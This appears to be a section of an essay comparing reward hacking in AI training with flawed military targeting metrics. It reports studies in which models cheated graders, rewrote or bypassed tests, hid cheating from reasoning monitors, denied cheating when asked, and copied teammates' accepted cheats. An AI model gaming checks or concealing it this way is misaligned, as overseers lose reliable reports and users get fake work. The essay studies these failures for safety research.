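Writing longer answers because they earn a higher reward and rewriting a test file are both reward hacking in the broad sense of earning a high reward in an unintended way. The training algorithm cannot distinguish them because it receives only a number. However, they need different remedies. Better labels and more comparisons can correct a reward that increases with length, but they will not protect a test file the model can rewrite.

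One way to tell whether the model cheated or the reward is wrong is to score the same work again with a grader the model cannot influence. The model cheated if the score drops sharply, and the reward is wrong if the score stays high but people still dislike the work.

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built this check into an experiment. They trained four open models on 1,461 hard programming problems with a grader that had known weaknesses. For example, a program could stop the grader before it recorded a failure. A second, stricter grader ran the same solutions but was not used in training. When the instructions described the weaknesses, all four models learned to pass the weak grader increasingly often while hardly ever passing the strict one. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

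The boundary is not always sharp. Some of the models wrote programs that simply contained the expected test answers. Such a program can pass even the strict grader because it returns the right outputs, so part of the problem is that the reward checks too few cases.

No reward is completely safe from either problem. According to Aouad and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true goal. A developer with such a proxy would in effect have specified the goal itself.

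### Cheating in recent models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, reports many clear cases of cheating. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program. On one of those research tasks, it cheated in every run. When asked to write a fast program, o3 instead found and returned the correct answer the grader had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing so that its solution appeared almost instantaneous.

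Unlike the boat-racing program, o3 could tell that this was not what the user wanted. When METR asked whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered "yes". Instructions to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. Even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. People who took METR's tests could earn money for a high score, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

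A model receives no reward during such a test, so the cheating presumably carries over from training. Hu and colleagues based their experiment on a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat using what it already knows about how testing software works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that cheating learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones.

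Character training does not seem to be enough to stop a model from learning to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, and two versions of it that had first received character training, in programming environments that rewarded cheating. Both character-trained versions still learned to cheat.

Punishing a model when it is caught cheating may teach it to hide the cheating. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the model's written reasoning. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the monitor was in effect a second proxy, and models under strong optimization kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. METR suggests using a monitor to find weaknesses in the grader and then fixing the grader, instead of training the model against the monitor.

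Models can also hide their cheating without any such penalty. In a second version of their experiment, Hu and colleagues taught the models about the testing software in advance instead of describing its weaknesses in the instructions. In their reasoning, two of the models then concealed or disguised about 30% of their cheats, and the other two nearly all of theirs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a more encouraging figure from another researcher, Thaman, who found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. But the models often presented the exploit as a legitimate solution, so these rationales were not always admissions of cheating.

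Cheating was still common in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, and that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. It tested five models, most of which would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Difficulty seems to matter more than ability. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui 2026) found that nearly every model tested searched for a leaked solution, mostly on the hardest programming problems, even though the researchers had removed all the leaks.

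Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

The newest results suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests of 25 scenarios that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a wide range is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on rewards inevitably causes cheating.

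A low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But in one environment, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the test measured how agents behave. The same line hardly changed the earlier Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, part of the apparent improvement comes from models recognizing tests of honesty.

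### How cheating spreads among agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so one agent's cheating can become an example for others. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. The reward was therefore wrong, and an agent had to break a rule to get it. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

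Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Only teams were told that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see, and Vaid traced most of the gap to that sentence. When he gave it to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. In the team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the shared record:

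| Model | No cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the cheat may show the agent a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. But an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated, so seeing a working method also seems to matter. Rejecting a cheat while leaving it visible is therefore a weak safeguard.

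The effect lasted within a conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Yet none of 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so cheating had not become a habit. No training took place, so the models themselves were not permanently changed.

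A cheat that one model learns in training can be copied by others. Hu and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat during training and showed ten of their passing solutions to other models. Claude Opus 4.7 then used the main trick in 85% of its own solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, however, the OpenAI models copied and the one Anthropic model did not. How readily a model copies evidently depends on the particular model and cheat, so neither study supports a general ranking of developers.

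A cheat can also start and spread without researchers planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One changed what a theorem's symbols meant, so that an unproven statement became trivially true and the automatic checker accepted it. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

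In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced that to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But after a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning. Hu and colleagues found that code review also reduced the number of cheats that reached the final product, although separate reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

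## Which lessons carry over to AI training and which do not

A lesson from targeting applies to AI training only if the cause behind it is also present in training. Training searches for whatever raises a score, so most lessons about scores carry over. Lessons about holding people to account mostly apply to the companies that train models, because a model has no career and doesn't follow the news.

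### Costs that the score leaves out

The planners at Hawija kept their casualty estimate low, but the estimate left out secondary explosions, which killed most of the victims. Leaving a harm out of an AI's reward has a similar effect. If the reward counts only whether a program passes its tests, a passing program that deletes the user's files gets the same reward as one that doesn't.

This lesson matters even more in training. Hoecherl points out that people can override a metric and take the problem to their superiors. A planner who learns that families live near a factory may cancel a strike that the estimate allows. A training algorithm receives only the reward, so it cannot make such an exception.

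Leaving a harm out of the reward does not immediately lead to the worst result, because a language model starts with tendencies from its earlier training. Under the KL penalty, which discourages straying from the original model, two answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so a model that rarely deleted files would still rarely delete them. But this protection lasts only while careful answers earn as much reward as careless ones. Suppose careless answers score one point higher because they finish the task more often. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, training multiplies their odds relative to careful answers by 2.7. If β is 0.1, it multiplies those odds by about 22,000.

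Hoecherl's "evil genie test" works for both armies and AI developers. The designers of a metric try to imagine a good outcome with a bad score, or a bad outcome with a good score, and if they succeed, the metric needs more work. He quotes a military joke that the safest network is one no one can access. That network would get a perfect score on a metric that counted only security breaches. But the test finds only the omissions that somebody thinks of, and training covers far more possibilities than a committee can consider.

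### Who checks the result

Colombian soldiers decided who was a guerrilla, killed him and reported the kill. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule against performance pay where "a person both diagnoses and cures the problem". They also mention that after the American retailer Sears tied its mechanics' pay to performance, the mechanics persuaded customers to pay for repairs their cars didn't need.

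A coding agent that can edit its own tests is in the same position, so this lesson carries over too. The reviewer may not need to be a different model. In the experiment where an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, Vaid used the same model as both worker and reviewer. But those cheats plainly broke a written rule, and two copies of a model probably share blind spots on subtler problems. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

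Reviewers who are separate from the party they judge also need evidence that the party did not produce. The assessors of the Tabqa strikes had not chosen the targets, but they relied on the military's own footage and missed two errors. A person who rates a model's answer by reading the model's explanation has a similar problem. Assessors can get outside evidence by visiting the bombed building, and raters can get it by running the model's code on hidden tests.

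In training, a check can also lose its independence after it has started to work. If developers add its result to the reward, training favours whatever behaviour satisfies it, as happened with the monitor that read models' reasoning. Developers therefore need to keep some checks for measurement only. Armies face a milder version of this problem. They can discipline officers based on an inspector's findings and still learn something from his next visit, because officers have far fewer chances to practise fooling him.

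### Familiar signs in new conditions

A sign that works in one place or period may fail in another. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although many civilians also use them. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), a 2021 book by the commander of Israel's Unit 8200 suggests that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could make someone look more suspicious. In October 2023 the Israeli military ordered more than one million residents of northern Gaza to leave within 24 hours. Civilians then had good reason to change address, and many may have lost or shared phones.

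In an invented district with 5,000 fighters and 95,000 civilians, 40% of fighters and 2% of civilians might change phones in a quiet month. The sign then flags 2,000 fighters and 1,900 civilians, so 51% of those flagged are fighters. If fighting and evacuation raise the civilian rate to 20%, the sign flags 19,000 civilians and the fighters' share falls below 10%, without anyone manipulating the sign.

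Manheim and Garrabrant call a related failure a change in regime. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built to measure. Reward models fail in a similar way when training produces answers unlike the ones people compared, so developers should expect the problem.

The change has a different source in training, though. War changed how civilians in Gaza lived, whatever score the army used. In training, optimizing for reward itself pushes the model into unfamiliar behavior, which makes it a case of Goodhart's law even on the narrow reading. Developers can also stop training, collect new comparisons and continue, whereas an army cannot pause a war to learn how displaced people use their phones. After an evacuation order, it would have to stop relying on the sign until analysts had retested it.

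### Penalties without deterrence

An officer who expects a court martial for a mistaken strike will want better evidence before he fires. This deterrence depends on him foreseeing the penalty and caring about his career. In AI training, a penalty is a negative number that the algorithm uses to make an action less likely, and it works whether or not the model foresees it. It therefore doesn't deter the way a court martial does, by making other officers who hear about it more careful.

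The arithmetic of the strike threshold carries over to AI training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why models guess when they don't know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The officer's formula, *C*/(*C* + *M*), then applies with *C* equal to λ and *M* equal to 1, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

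Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question include a confidence target *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points for a target of 90%.

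Human raters can create the same imbalance because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes adding a reward term that measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. In the paper's experiments, this improved both accuracy and the confidence estimates.

A penalty in the reward may not influence the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier method that penalized mistakes more heavily when the user set a higher confidence target. Models trained this way behaved almost the same at every target.

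They traced the failure to a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones always get +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for a mistake was 1 point or 9. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty had little effect.

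He and colleagues removed the division and limited the largest penalties as training went on. As they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined grew from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model therefore responded to the penalty but fell short of the 90% target.

An army's penalties usually fail because investigators seldom find the mistakes. In the earlier training method, the grader found and penalized every mistake, but the algorithm then discarded the size of the penalty. Both armies and developers need to check whether a penalty changes behaviour, since even a large one may have no effect.

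One of Vaid's experiments comes closer to ordinary deterrence. The audit notice that reduced copying of an accepted cheat also said that the cheating teammate had been penalized. Because the notice combined the reversal and the penalty, the experiment cannot show whether the penalty itself made any difference.

Promotion in an army both motivates officers and selects them, and only the selection carries over to AI training. The hope of becoming a general motivates colonels, but developers cannot rely on a model in training to have a similar ambition. Promotion also selects officers who do well on the army's measures, and developers similarly keep the versions of a model that do best on benchmarks. A flawed benchmark can therefore favour flawed models even if no model was trying to pass it.

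### Press exposure and refusal

In Colombia, the killings fell sharply after the press exposed the Soacha murders in 2008. Officials had to protect their reputations, and the government changed its rules. A news story about a cheating model may likewise push its developer to fix the reward, but it puts no pressure on the model. The lesson about exposure therefore applies to AI companies and their regulators, and exposure works only if outsiders can learn what happened.

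Refusal also depends on people who can act independently. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, describes an Israeli reservist who volunteered for intelligence work after the attacks of 7 October 2023. As the war continued, he found the number of dead in Gaza increasingly hard to accept. He and 41 other reservists signed an open letter explaining why they would no longer serve in the war. Their refusal deprived the army of skilled people and showed the public that insiders objected, but its effect was limited because an army can replace people who refuse.

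A model can also refuse, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported the faulty test instead of copying a teammate's cheat. But such behaviour results largely from training, and developers who reward completed tasks but not justified refusals will make refusals rarer. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so they are likely to make similar choices in similar situations. Forty-two reservists reached their decisions separately, so their agreement is better evidence that something is wrong than 42 refusals from one model would be.

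Refusals can still help developers by revealing a bad test or a harmful instruction, but they can't replace an outside check on the developers.

### Outcomes that leaders wanted

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a breakdown in the relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". Bystander deaths that commanders knowingly accepted fall outside this definition, even if the decision to accept them was unlawful. Human Rights Watch researcher Zach Campbell made a similar point about Israel's targeting software in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, saying that how an army uses such systems comes down to "human decisions".

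Developers cannot learn how to fix reward misspecification from such cases, because nothing was misspecified. The closest counterpart in AI is a developer deliberately training a model to do something harmful, such as writing fraudulent messages. A better reward model would make the fraud more effective. The remedies are laws, outside oversight and people willing to stop the project.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether leaders wanted an outcome or were slow to notice it, but it helps to look at how they respond to reliable evidence. A commander who learns that a rule kills far more civilians than he expected and keeps it anyway has accepted those deaths, whatever he intended at first. The same test applies to a company that learns its reward is making a product harmful and keeps using that reward.

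### Why limiting optimization leaves one-way accountability in place

An army could imitate the KL penalty by examining fewer possible targets, but this would not raise its strike threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, an army that faced almost no consequences for mistakes struck all of them, and 350 were civilian. If it examined a random half of the sites, it would strike 500, and about 175 would be civilian. Fewer civilians would die, but about 35% of the sites it struck would still be civilian.

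Training has the same limitation. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and cannot tell which answer is right. If wrong answers lose no points, answering earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the ideal trained model's odds of answering rather than saying "I don't know" are 7.4 times what they were before training. Raising β to 1 reduces this factor to 1.2. A stronger penalty therefore weakens the incentive to guess, but it never makes the model more likely to say "I don't know" than it was before training.

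If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering lowers the score by 0.6 points on average. With β at 1, training then multiplies the odds of answering rather than saying "I don't know" by 0.55. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask test designers to change the scoring of existing benchmarks, because a few extra honesty tests would be outweighed by the many that reward guessing. An army in the same position would need to investigate mistaken strikes and hold commanders accountable for them.

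### Cheating agents and military norms

Vaid compares the spread of cheating among AI agents to what psychologists call descriptive norms, meaning that people tend to do what they see others in their group doing. People also follow a rule less when they see others approve of someone breaking it. Something similar happens in a military unit when officers see colleagues rewarded for filing false reports or skipping checks.

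Some of Vaid's evidence suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. He used a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was processing cheating as allowed. He set the scale at 0 for a model working alone and 1 for a model told it could cheat. The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, so this is only modest support.

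Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. When the record showed that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, but none did when the record was empty. Soldiers may feel a similar pressure when honest units keep missing a quota, though the agents may simply have learned from the failures that correct code would not pass.

The comparison with norms is weaker when a cheater endorses cheating. Experienced soldiers can teach newcomers that an illegal practice is normal, but in Vaid's experiment, a chat message in which the cheater endorsed its method made almost no difference. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and without it, 54 of 84 did.

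Norms in an army also survive when people leave. Officers who benefited from a practice may rise to senior positions, train their successors and punish those who object. Vaid's agents had no careers and could not punish anyone, and the habit of cheating mostly did not pass to their replacements. An army also can't erase its officers' memories the way developers can delete a shared record or start a new conversation.

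Cheating could last longer if developers stored accepted cheats in a permanent shared memory or trained new models on them. Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting misbehaviour. For now, his results are good evidence that visible approval spreads cheating within a group of agents, but weak evidence about how corrupt institutions survive for years.

### When strike records become training labels

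An army's failure to count its mistakes could directly cause a flaw in an AI system. Suppose an army's past strikes killed 1,000 people, including 300 civilians, but the army recorded only 30 of the dead as civilians. It then trains a targeting model on these records, which label 97% of the dead as fighters when only 70% were.

The damage depends on why the army chose each person. In this invented example, the army struck some people because they carried weapons and others because they swapped SIM cards. It recorded one civilian death in ten in both groups.

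| Reason for the strike | People killed | Actual fighters | Actual civilians | Civilians in the records | Actual share of fighters | Share of fighters in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying weapons | 600 | 570 | 30 | 3 | 95% | 99.5% |
| Swapping SIM cards | 400 | 130 | 270 | 27 | 32.5% | 93% |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 30 | 70% | 97% |

The records do not show the large difference between the two signs. Most of the people killed for swapping SIM cards were civilians, but a model trained on the records would estimate that this sign is right 93% of the time. That is above the 91% threshold for striking, which comes from treating a mistaken strike as ten times as bad as a missed target.

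A severe penalty in the reward would not solve this. Suppose the model earns 1 point for choosing someone whom the army later records as a fighter, loses 10 for a recorded civilian, and earns nothing for leaving a person alone. Striking people who swap SIM cards then earns about 0.26 points on average, so training encourages it. With correct labels, each such strike would lose about 6.4 points on average. The penalty for killing civilians is strict, but the records seldom trigger it, so one-way accountability has become reward misspecification.

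More data would not help if the army kept recording deaths in the same way. Even if a sign selected only civilians, the records would still label 90% of them as fighters. The model would look excellent when tested on records that the developers had set aside. A program that labelled all 1,000 people as fighters would be 97% accurate according to the records but 70% accurate in reality.

Limiting optimization wouldn't help either, because the model has learned the labels correctly. The army would have to correct the records. If independent investigators examined 50 randomly chosen deaths from the SIM-card strikes, they would expect to find about 34 civilians, while the records would show three or four, so even this small sample would expose the problem. The sample would include only people who were killed, so investigators would need other evidence to learn how well the model judged people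 whom the army had considered and spared.

No public evidence shows that an army has trained a targeting model on biased records of its own strikes, although some of the conditions for doing so exist. The best information about how a targeting model learns comes from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200. Human Rights Watch believes the presentation described Lavender or another tool based on the same technology. The tool starts with people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group and searches the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. Its labels therefore seem to come from earlier suspicions, not from investigations of who died in strikes.

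Those labels can also be wrong. Fortune reports that Lavender's training data included some Palestinian civil defence workers. A model that learned from them could treat the habits of rescue workers as signs of militancy. The labels would then not match the true goal, but the cause would be a broad or careless definition of a militant, a mistake the army could have made before any strike.

There is also evidence of false casualty reports. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compares an internal database of dead militants with official statements. Israeli officials had generally claimed one or two civilian deaths for each militant, but the database implied about five. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops told the magazine that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

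A model trained on such reports would learn from badly biased labels, but one trained on the internal database might learn from much better ones. Nobody outside the military knows whether developers used either. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. If there was none, false strike reports could not have corrupted the model during use, nor could accurate ones have improved it.

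Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force and for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. To settle which lessons carry over to AI training, investigators would need to know where the training labels came from, who assigned them and whether anyone corrected them after a strike.

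### The case for keeping the analogy

Targeting is still worth comparing with AI training, mainly because selection on an imperfect score can fail in the same way whether people or algorithms do the selecting. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that such failures occur both in algorithms and in human systems that rely on metrics. A commander can see why a score that omits civilians is dangerous without understanding reward models. AI developers can learn from Colombia what may happen when nobody checks reported successes.

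The comparison also becomes more useful as armies automate. Hoecherl warns that fewer people will be left to notice when a measure is inadequate. He wants officers to question metrics before software optimizes them, and to write down the values that no metric covers. The strike records add to his case, since an army that trains models on its own reports will have institutional failures and training failures in the same system. Engineers who know only about reward models might not think to check who produced the casualty counts.

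Supporters of the analogy can also argue that misapplying Goodhart's law may do little harm. Independent checks, hidden tests and careful records are good precautions whether a proxy failed because of optimization or for some other reason. Delaying them until investigators establish the cause could also lead to more deaths.

This is a good argument for borrowing precautions but a weaker one for using the analogy to explain a particular failure. At Minab, a better target score would not have corrected the old database entry, and asking for fewer targets would have helped only if staff had used the extra time to check that entry. If investigators of the strikes in Gaza describe the limit on bystander deaths as a faulty metric, they may recommend better software without ever asking who approved the limit.

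Goodhart's law also only partly explains the strike-records example. It correctly predicts that a model will exploit any difference between its labels and reality, but it does not explain why the army recorded only 30 of 300 civilian deaths. A developer who considered only optimization might keep adjusting the model while the same offices continued to produce false labels. The commanders and investigators who decide how the army counts civilian deaths are the people who can correct those labels.
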